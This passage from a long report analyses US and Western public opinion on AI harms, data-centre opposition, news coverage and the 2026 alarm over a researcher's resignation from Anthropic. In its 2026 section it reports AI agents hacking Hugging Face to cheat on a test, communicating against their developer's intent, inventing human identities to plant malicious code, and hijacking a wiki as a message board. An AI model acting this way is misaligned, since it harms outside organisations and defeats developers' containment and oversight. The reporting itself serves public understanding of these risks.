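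Many parents were already uneasy about AI before the Raine lawsuit. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of Trippenbach's team work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Among parents, 52 per cent worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI and 69 per cent about a romantic relationship. A year later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported whether 1,320 American citizens expected AI to bring harm or benefit in 13 areas of life. On children's safety online, those who expected harm outnumbered those who expected benefit by 50 percentage points. Privacy had the widest gap, at 63 points, and jobs the third widest, at 46. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how much the lawsuits changed opinion.

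A few terrible cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so a memorable story like Adam Raine's can make such cases seem common.

### Data centres

AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. They became news as opposition grew through a series of local disputes, not because of any single event. By the summer of 2026, there were protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

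On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The votes took place in ten states. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among the voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Democratic candidates in Texas, for offices from US senator to agriculture commissioner, campaigned on the subject. Places that hold such votes aren't typical, because a vote usually requires a local fight first.

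National polls show similar results, though. The table compares three survey series on building data centres in the respondent's own area: Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (a survey of voters), Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, and the Annenberg surveys.

| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opposed among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
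| Change Research | March 2025 | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | about 25% | about 74% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |

The three polls from the spring of 2026 nearly agree when people who took neither side are excluded. Those people made up 30 per cent of Annenberg's respondents, which helps explain why its figure was 49 per cent and Gallup's was 71 per cent. In Gallup's survey, fewer people (53 per cent) objected to a nuclear power plant in their area.

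Americans also came to view the effects of data centres more negatively. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that between January and August, the share who considered them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 per cent, and the share who considered them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent. In AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), 53 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, attribute much of that increase to Democrats.

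Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Donald Trump has accused communities that block them of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Yet 54 per cent of Republicans in the summer Annenberg survey opposed new data centres nearby, compared with 69 per cent of Democrats. Trump's support for data centres may have kept the Republican figure lower, but a political leader's view probably counts for less when people can look at their own electricity bill.

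Little of this opposition is about what AI systems might do. When Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI.

### What the news reported

Two studies by the same team show which harms English-language news associated with AI between January 2022 and October 2024, before the Raine lawsuit and most of the fights over data centres. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 articles about AI from national news sites in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 that described at least one harm and to sort the harms into categories. One article could count in several categories.

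| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, financial instability, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Damage to mental health, over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
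| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water and energy use | 1.9% |

Economic harms, including job losses, appeared in 25.3 per cent of the articles that described a harm, three and a half times as many as existential risk did. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 articles about AI. Among articles describing a harm, it was more common in outlets on the political right (9.1 per cent) than in those on the left (6.8 per cent).

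These percentages are approximate, because about 15 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong when the team compared them with its own on 1,060 harms. The instructions may also have contained an error. The team's second paper prints a prompt with a very similar list of categories, but it defines "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the entry on ethics. If the first study used that wording, only the category's name told the model what to look for. The model still found at least 70 per cent of the existential harms that the human coders had marked, so an accurate count would probably also be small.

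The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, nearly two-thirds of them American. It sorts harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common in South Africa (45 per cent of articles) and the United States (37 per cent), while deliberate misuse was the most common in the other four countries. No domain is limited to existential risk. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 14 to 21 per cent of articles, depending on the country, but it also includes products that work badly.

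Coverage in the same category sometimes made opposite complaints in right-wing and left-wing American outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 25 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets were often referring to AI that was biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets were often referring to AI that denied mortgages to people of colour. On system safety, right-wing outlets focused on extinction and mass harm, and left-wing outlets on weak safeguards and unreliable products. Both studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

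Job losses were prominent in the news and most people expected them, which is consistent with agenda-setting, although reporters and readers may both have been responding to the same layoffs and forecasts. Past coverage can quickly become a poor guide to public concern, as the example of data centres shows. Environmental harm hardly featured in the news up to October 2024, but less than two years later half of Americans were very concerned about it. Coverage must have grown in between, but no comparable study has measured it.

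### Which messages people find most persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether everyday harms also make better campaign messages. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, to 1,063 people in the United States. The participants were recruited from online panels and weighted to resemble the population. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

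Overall, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk also came last or second to last in most demographic groups. The abstract says that it did worst across all demographics, but the paper reports that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so they can't call every one important. But it only ranks the messages and doesn't show how many people each would persuade. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly worded message about extinction could have done the same for existential risk.

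Most importantly, people who say a message would make them act may not do so. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Messages about children varied least in their scores, so they may be the safer choice for a campaign.

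Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death. They may respond better when they can picture how it would happen. The test also took place almost a year before September 2026, when the extinction message reached a much larger audience.

### Should campaigners lead with everyday harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophe, but they favour campaigning on jobs and children. They argue that politicians won't stand up to the AI industry unless voters care, and that these are the issues voters care about. They say anger over a teenager's death could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could later apply these rules to more dangerous systems.

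The case against this strategy is that politicians may give people exactly what they ask for. Parents may get age checks, workers may get retraining, and a town may get its data centre moved to the next county, but none of these would stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, and say campaigners would have to link each harm deliberately to broader rules. Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite approach and led their book with extinction. They want a treaty, and it is hard to see how voters would come to demand it if campaigners avoided the reason for it.

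Campaigns about everyday harms could also help reduce catastrophic risks, depending on which rules they win. Mandatory testing could fairly easily cover both, if the tests looked for dangerous abilities as well as harmful advice. Liability would help less, because the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when a disaster would leave nobody to sue. Blocking data centres could slow the growth of computing power, as supporters of a pause want, but a company that one town turns away can build in another town or abroad.

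California's chatbot law and SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks, had largely separate origins. The chatbot law came in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53, so it did not crowd out the broader law. It didn't help to produce SB 53 either, since SB 53 grew out of a bill that the governor had vetoed almost a year before the Raine lawsuit.

### Does one worry lead to another?

Leading with everyday harms would work better if people who began to worry about jobs or children went on to worry about catastrophe. Elsey and Moss found that the same people often hold both kinds of worry, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little sign that warnings of catastrophe distract from everyday harms. But neither finding shows that worry about everyday harms causes worry about catastrophe.

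Dislike of data centres seems to be largely separate from people's opinion of AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, but the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country fell only slightly, from 42 to 39 per cent. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent. Frequent users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country (29 against 54 per cent), yet they were almost as likely to oppose local data centres (60 against 64 per cent).

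Worry about jobs is more closely connected with the opinion that AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11. Both increases were larger than among adults as a whole. But the Gallup and Annenberg questions were not about extinction, and someone who thinks AI does more harm than good may have only layoffs in mind. The polls that Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed in 2025 suggest that the connection doesn't extend to fears of extinction. In some of them, concern about specific harms such as job losses and deepfakes was rising, while concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 per cent.

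## The alarm of 2026: model incidents, a resignation and a call to slow down

Before 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI had to rely mostly on argument, while campaigners on jobs, children and data centres could point to particular people and places. The first group gained concrete examples that summer, when three leading companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, a little-known researcher resigned with a warning much like earlier ones, but it drew many times as much attention.

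### January to August: an essay, a restricted model and several break-ins

In January Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought that AI systems more capable than any human expert might be only a year or two away. He warned of systems acting against their makers' wishes, terrorists with biological weapons, governments using AI to seize total power, and mass unemployment. He considered the world much closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. He thought it unrealistic to stop the technology or even slow it much, since others would carry on, but eight months later he was calling for the industry to slow down.

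In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that the company would not offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Withholding a product as dangerous attracts news coverage and advertises the product, so there was reason to check the claim. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

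The first break-in became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and another, still in internal testing, that OpenAI described as "even more capable". Days later Anthropic announced that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and in early August Meta reported a similar case (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their testing while they added monitoring and guardrails (Associated Press, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026).

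At first the public had little more than the companies' own accounts. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which it took no payment from OpenAI. The team found that 1,200 agents had been communicating, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, had expected to learn that a few agents had got loose.

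Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes these findings and two other cases. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented human identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute later said no harm resulted. In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had apparently known for months without telling anyone.

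Much of the coverage described AI as "going rogue". Techdirt objects that the phrase treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Veiga uses it for any AI that does something beyond its assigned task, which would include minor errors, but many readers probably imagine a rebellion. METR found that the agents attacked a real company in order to cheat on a test, which is less dramatic than a rebellion. The case is still concerning because it is a large example of a problem safety researchers have long worried about, in which systems pursue a goal by means nobody intended.

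Veiga also notes that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how the products behave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how well companies contain their models, because a company that tests a model without its usual guardrails relies on the test environment to contain it.

Like the Raine case, the Hugging Face attack was close to a textbook focusing event. It was sudden, it hit a particular company, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and most officials probably learned of it from the news. It also prompted people inside the industry to act. In July, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But Lichtenberg (2026) judged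 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that no earlier exit or mass statement had produced a political response like the one in September.

### The week of 8 September

On Tuesday 8 September the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic. About 18 minutes later Coxon announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026). He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first big stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

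In the third post he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who admitted this fear in private toned it down for the press. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He objected that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the competitive pressure and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone, but he did not call that work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

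Coxon began giving interviews the same day. Joe Rogan also released an episode of his popular podcast that day, with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", as the guest.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

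Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, but news coverage quickly adopted it. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god". By 14 September, Veiga was attributing the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger, and giving it as 10 per cent instead of "more than" 10 per cent.

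Politicians reacted almost as fast. By 10 September Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill he had already been working on to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty between several countries, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

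On Saturday 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He was worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, "including at Anthropic", and because agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be able to seize control of the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed a plan for companies and governments in which Anthropic would limit its own pace and let outside evaluators watch. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

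In paddo's view, Coxon and Amodei agreed only about the diagnosis. Coxon had suggested a ban and objected to private companies deciding for everyone, while Amodei proposed that Anthropic keep building at a speed it chose for itself. That is a fair description of the September essay. Anthropic usually defends its position by arguing that if a careful company stops, a careless one takes the lead. This argument has some force against asking Anthropic to stop alone, but much less against the temporary ban Coxon mentioned, which would also hold back the careless company if governments could enforce it and China joined.

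### Why this resignation and not Jan Leike's?

Safety researchers had resigned with public warnings before. The view counts below come from Lichtenberg and, for the last figure, paddo.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Left | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Work | Co-led the team on controlling AI smarter than people | Safeguards | Pretraining |
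| Best-known words | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | "gambling with our lives" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within two days, 169 million by 13 September |

X counts a view each time a post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can be counted more than once. The Associated Press therefore overstated the evidence when it reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. X may also have changed how it recommends posts since 2024. But Leike's post had been up for more than two years when Lichtenberg compared them, which gave it more time to collect views. These problems are unlikely to explain a 28-fold gap.

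The largest view counts also belong only to Coxon's opening post, which didn't explicitly mention extinction. The third post, with the claim that AI could kill everyone, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. The first had passed 100 million by then. Many people must have come across the extinction claim through the news or other people's posts, or not at all.

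One explanation is that events over the summer had made people more receptive to the message. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says earlier warnings had failed to catch on. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and visible AI progress had changed that by September. His example of progress is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of a million-dollar prize problem. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague who also credits the Hugging Face attack, along with growing unease about data centres and jobs.

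Sharma's resignation post offers a rough test of whether anxiety had simply been building up since 2024. If it had, his post should have drawn more views than Leike's, but it drew about a sixth as many (though over only two days). So whatever made the difference probably came after February 2026. The break-ins and the advance in mathematics fit that timing better than data centres and jobs do, because most Americans already expected AI to eliminate jobs, and opposition to data centres had grown sharply during 2025. The effects of the break-ins and of AI progress are hard to separate, since hacking into a well-defended company also demonstrates ability. But the break-ins seem more likely to have caused fear, because few people feel threatened by an advance in fluid mathematics.

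This explanation is incomplete. The July letter came after the Hugging Face disclosure, and more than a thousand insiders backed it, some of them very senior, but it caused no comparable reaction. Several more cases came out between the letter and the resignation, and perhaps people needed more than one before they reacted. If not, the incidents made a huge reaction possible but were not enough to cause it.

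Coxon's standing as an insider doesn't fill the gap. Leike was far more senior and had worked on exactly the problem he was warning about. Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks it absurd to call him entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, but he was still well below Leike. Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, according to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites. Most of the "3 years of working at the lab" in *Fortune*'s headline on the Associated Press story were therefore at OpenAI, which makes the headline misleading.

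Coxon gave up equity by leaving. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had resigned two months before his shares would have vested, or become his. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but it wasn't in the post that most people saw.

His colleagues' support may have mattered more than his own position. paddo argues that the post spread because people still working at the laboratories confirmed it, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called this a preference cascade. This happens when people who have kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start to say so. Hubinger replied early enough to have helped, but it is impossible to tell how many of the first night's views resulted from his reply.

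paddo exaggerates the contrast with earlier resignations, which he says met with silence from the companies. In 2024 Sam Altman answered Leike publicly, conceding that he was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". But Altman was admitting to unfinished work, and Hubinger was admitting that his employer's product might kill everyone. The second admission was much bigger news, and it gave journalists and politicians a senior figure to cite besides a young man they had never heard of.

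Planned publicity can explain why Coxon's thread spread quickly at first, but probably not the size of its effect. Coxon had spoken to the *Wall Street Journal* beforehand, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The big warnings of earlier years were also planned, yet none had a similar effect. The extinction statement came with a press release, and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence had famous signatories, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

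That leaves a good deal to chance. People on social media mostly see what others have already shared, so a small early advantage can grow until two similar posts have very different audiences. Lambert believes that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would go. The most plausible account is that the summer's incidents made a large reaction possible, preparation and Hubinger's reply helped start it, and luck had much to do with its size. If later resignations regularly draw tens of millions of views, that would suggest the public had become more receptive, whereas a return to one or two million would suggest Coxon was mostly lucky.

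### The dispute over who arranged the publicity

Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but on 24 September Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) disputed this. Its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking his interviews. One source, whom it described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires argued that the public should know who was behind a story influencing how the country regulates AI.

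Others had already suspected a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company, and that effective altruists helped him choose when to leave. Their movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, was harsher and described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

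Lambert had described much the same facts as "opportunistic media coordination". He suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups about his plans shortly beforehand and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. The *Wall Street Journal* exclusive looked to paddo like an ordinary press embargo, where a newspaper gets a story early if it agrees not to publish before a set time.

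The exclusive alone shows that Coxon prepared the announcement, and there is nothing improper about that. Whether he misled people about DEY. depends on when he made his denial and when the firm began working for him. He was young, with a hundred million views and no press office, and might well have hired help the next morning. The claim about Soares is more awkward because it suggests the firm knew in advance, but it comes from one anonymous source.

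If Coxon did mislead reporters, they should be more careful with claims only he can vouch for, such as what executives told him in private. They would have no new reason to doubt Hubinger, who gave his own opinion under his own name. Hinton's warning in 2023 was persuasive partly because he had changed his mind. Coxon can't claim the same, because, as Goertzel pointed out, he was already afraid when he arrived at OpenAI.

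### What the sceptics objected to

Few of the sceptics thought AI was safe. Lambert considers total extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating. He complains that people use "existential risk" for very different outcomes, though he credits Hubinger with writing plainly about killing all humans.

Lambert disagrees mainly about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will do more and more of the research on its own successors, so that each generation arrives faster and is more capable than the last. He agrees that AI already speeds up the work, but argues that people still have to make decisions and share out scarce computing power, and that models far better than humans at mathematics and programming remain weak in intuition and creativity. He expects what he calls lossy self-improvement,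 in which each round of effort brings real but limited gains. That would give companies and governments time to notice and correct failures. They may not have that time if each round removes the obstacles to the next, and Coxon's alarm would then be much more reasonable. Lambert says the insiders who expect the faster outcome have been right about AI's progress "again and again", although that doesn't make them right about what follows.

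Lambert also thinks that many staff at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with the outside world and work with "a religious energy". This is a reason to treat their estimates with caution, since people who spend their days together can talk each other into mistaken beliefs. They could become overconfident about safety as well as too fearful, though, and overconfidence would be the worse problem.

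Marcus, who rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, suggests that Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but not especially qualified to judge whether they were right. Marcus thinks journalists too rarely made this distinction.

Ball makes a broader complaint about expertise. He was dismayed at how little journalists had asked about where the claims came from, and thinks they assumed that those who build the technology must know best. In his view the industry has spent years encouraging the belief that its own genius is too advanced for anyone else to judge. (In *Fortune*, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the related charge that such warnings help to sell the product.)

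Ball is right that knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on how societies collapse, and the *Newsnight* exchange is a good example of an interviewer with no follow-up question. He is less convincing when he says the industry imposed the story. He traces it to Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and none of them sold AI. The companies adopted an argument that outsiders had been making for years, often against the companies.

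### Trump, OpenAI and the training delay

President Trump responded on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. Veiga reports that Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but acknowledged the need for some regulation. This was a small concession from a government whose vice-president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris the year before. The administration had already become keener to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, so the shift was smaller than it might seem.

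Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because of concerns about AI safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had been preparing to do so. Delaying can be a real sacrifice because it postpones raising a great deal of money. Having public shareholders may also make it harder for a company to put safety before growth. But companies delay going public for many reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was the main one.

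In October, Anthropic acted on its own proposal for outside evaluators, announcing that six METR staff had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

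The six-week training delay partly addresses paddo's complaint that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. It is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and no leading laboratory had made a similar concession in response to the 2023 pause letter. But the delay may do very little to reduce the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller experiments, and the delay did not apply to other companies. It also fell well short of the temporary ban Coxon had in mind.

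### Whether coverage had fallen by December

No one seems to have published a count of news about AI risk from the summer to December 2026, so it is unclear how coverage changed over that period. Interest in Coxon's post, however, was slowing within days. The post gained more than 100 million views by 10 September and fewer than 70 million in the next three days, which is typical of content that spreads quickly online.

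The story itself lasted longer. TIME published Perrigo's long report, *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), on 15 September, Pirate Wires was still investigating Coxon on the 24th, and Ball and Serazio were writing about the panic a month after it began. But by then these writers were asking who had organised the alarm, who profited from it and why journalists had believed it. Because a resignation is a single event, interest in this one had probably faded a good deal by December. Interest in AI risk may not have faded with it, because Amodei's delay gave reporters a new reason to cover the subject.

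The fairest comparison for December is early summer, before the break-ins became public, because almost any month would look quiet beside September. If December's coverage of AI risk was still well above that earlier level, some of the increase had lasted. Even if coverage had fallen all the way back, that would be weak support for Downs's cycle, because three months is too short to tell whether people had grown bored or there was only a pause between events.

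## Concern and voting priority in the US elections of November 2026

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The midterms are a good test of whether concern about AI had become a voting priority, because people with many worries still have only one vote in each race. In late September, nearly three-quarters of adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when pollsters asked people to choose the issue that mattered most, only one or two per cent named AI.

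### The jump of 2023 and the plateau after it

Pew Research Center's regular question about AI in daily life shows how the share of worried Americans has changed.

| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that the 2021 question differed slightly, in that it began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew still treats the results as one trend, but the 2021 figure is a little less comparable than the others.

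Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022, when few people had yet tried ChatGPT. Those months also included the Bing chatbot's strange conversations, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Pew didn't ask the question in between, so its figures can't show how much each of these contributed.

The plateau is more surprising, because the share of worried people hardly changed over the next three years despite the lawsuits over teenage suicides, the warnings about jobs and the fights over data centres. Perhaps news about AI changed many minds while the subject was new, and afterwards mostly confirmed what people already thought. If so, campaigners can't expect each new wave of coverage to add many more worried people. Concern didn't fall either, which is evidence against the idea that people simply got bored.

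But a flat line can hide large changes in opinion. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened by 2026 would have given Pew the same answer both times. Shifts in opposite directions among different groups can also cancel out. Pew finished its 2026 interviews on 28 June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the series can't show how the alarm that summer and autumn affected public opinion.

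### Polls after the September alarm

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not to stop it.
- In a poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
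- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.
- In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The figures probably come from the survey for which AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September.
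- Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Roser reports that 17 per cent called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2 per cent "extremely good".

These results show that concern was high, but not that the alarm in September had raised it. Measuring a change requires answers to the same question from before the alarm. Quinnipiac had these for one question, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. In September, the figures were 53 and 34 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the alarm had no detectable effect on this answer.

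That doesn't settle the matter, because the question is about daily life. A person could read Coxon's posts, come to fear for humanity's survival, and still expect AI to be useful at work. The survival question is a much better measure of what he was warning about, but Quinnipiac's release doesn't compare the answers with an earlier poll. YouGov did report that concerns were "rising quickly". At most, we can say that fear of AI probably rose in September, while expectations about its everyday effects didn't.

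Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is 27 points higher than the 46 per cent who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Some of that difference may be real growth, but nobody can say how much, because the polls differ in method and wording. Quinnipiac telephones people at random, while YouGov surveys an online panel. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" survival is also a much weaker claim than the end of the human race, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned".

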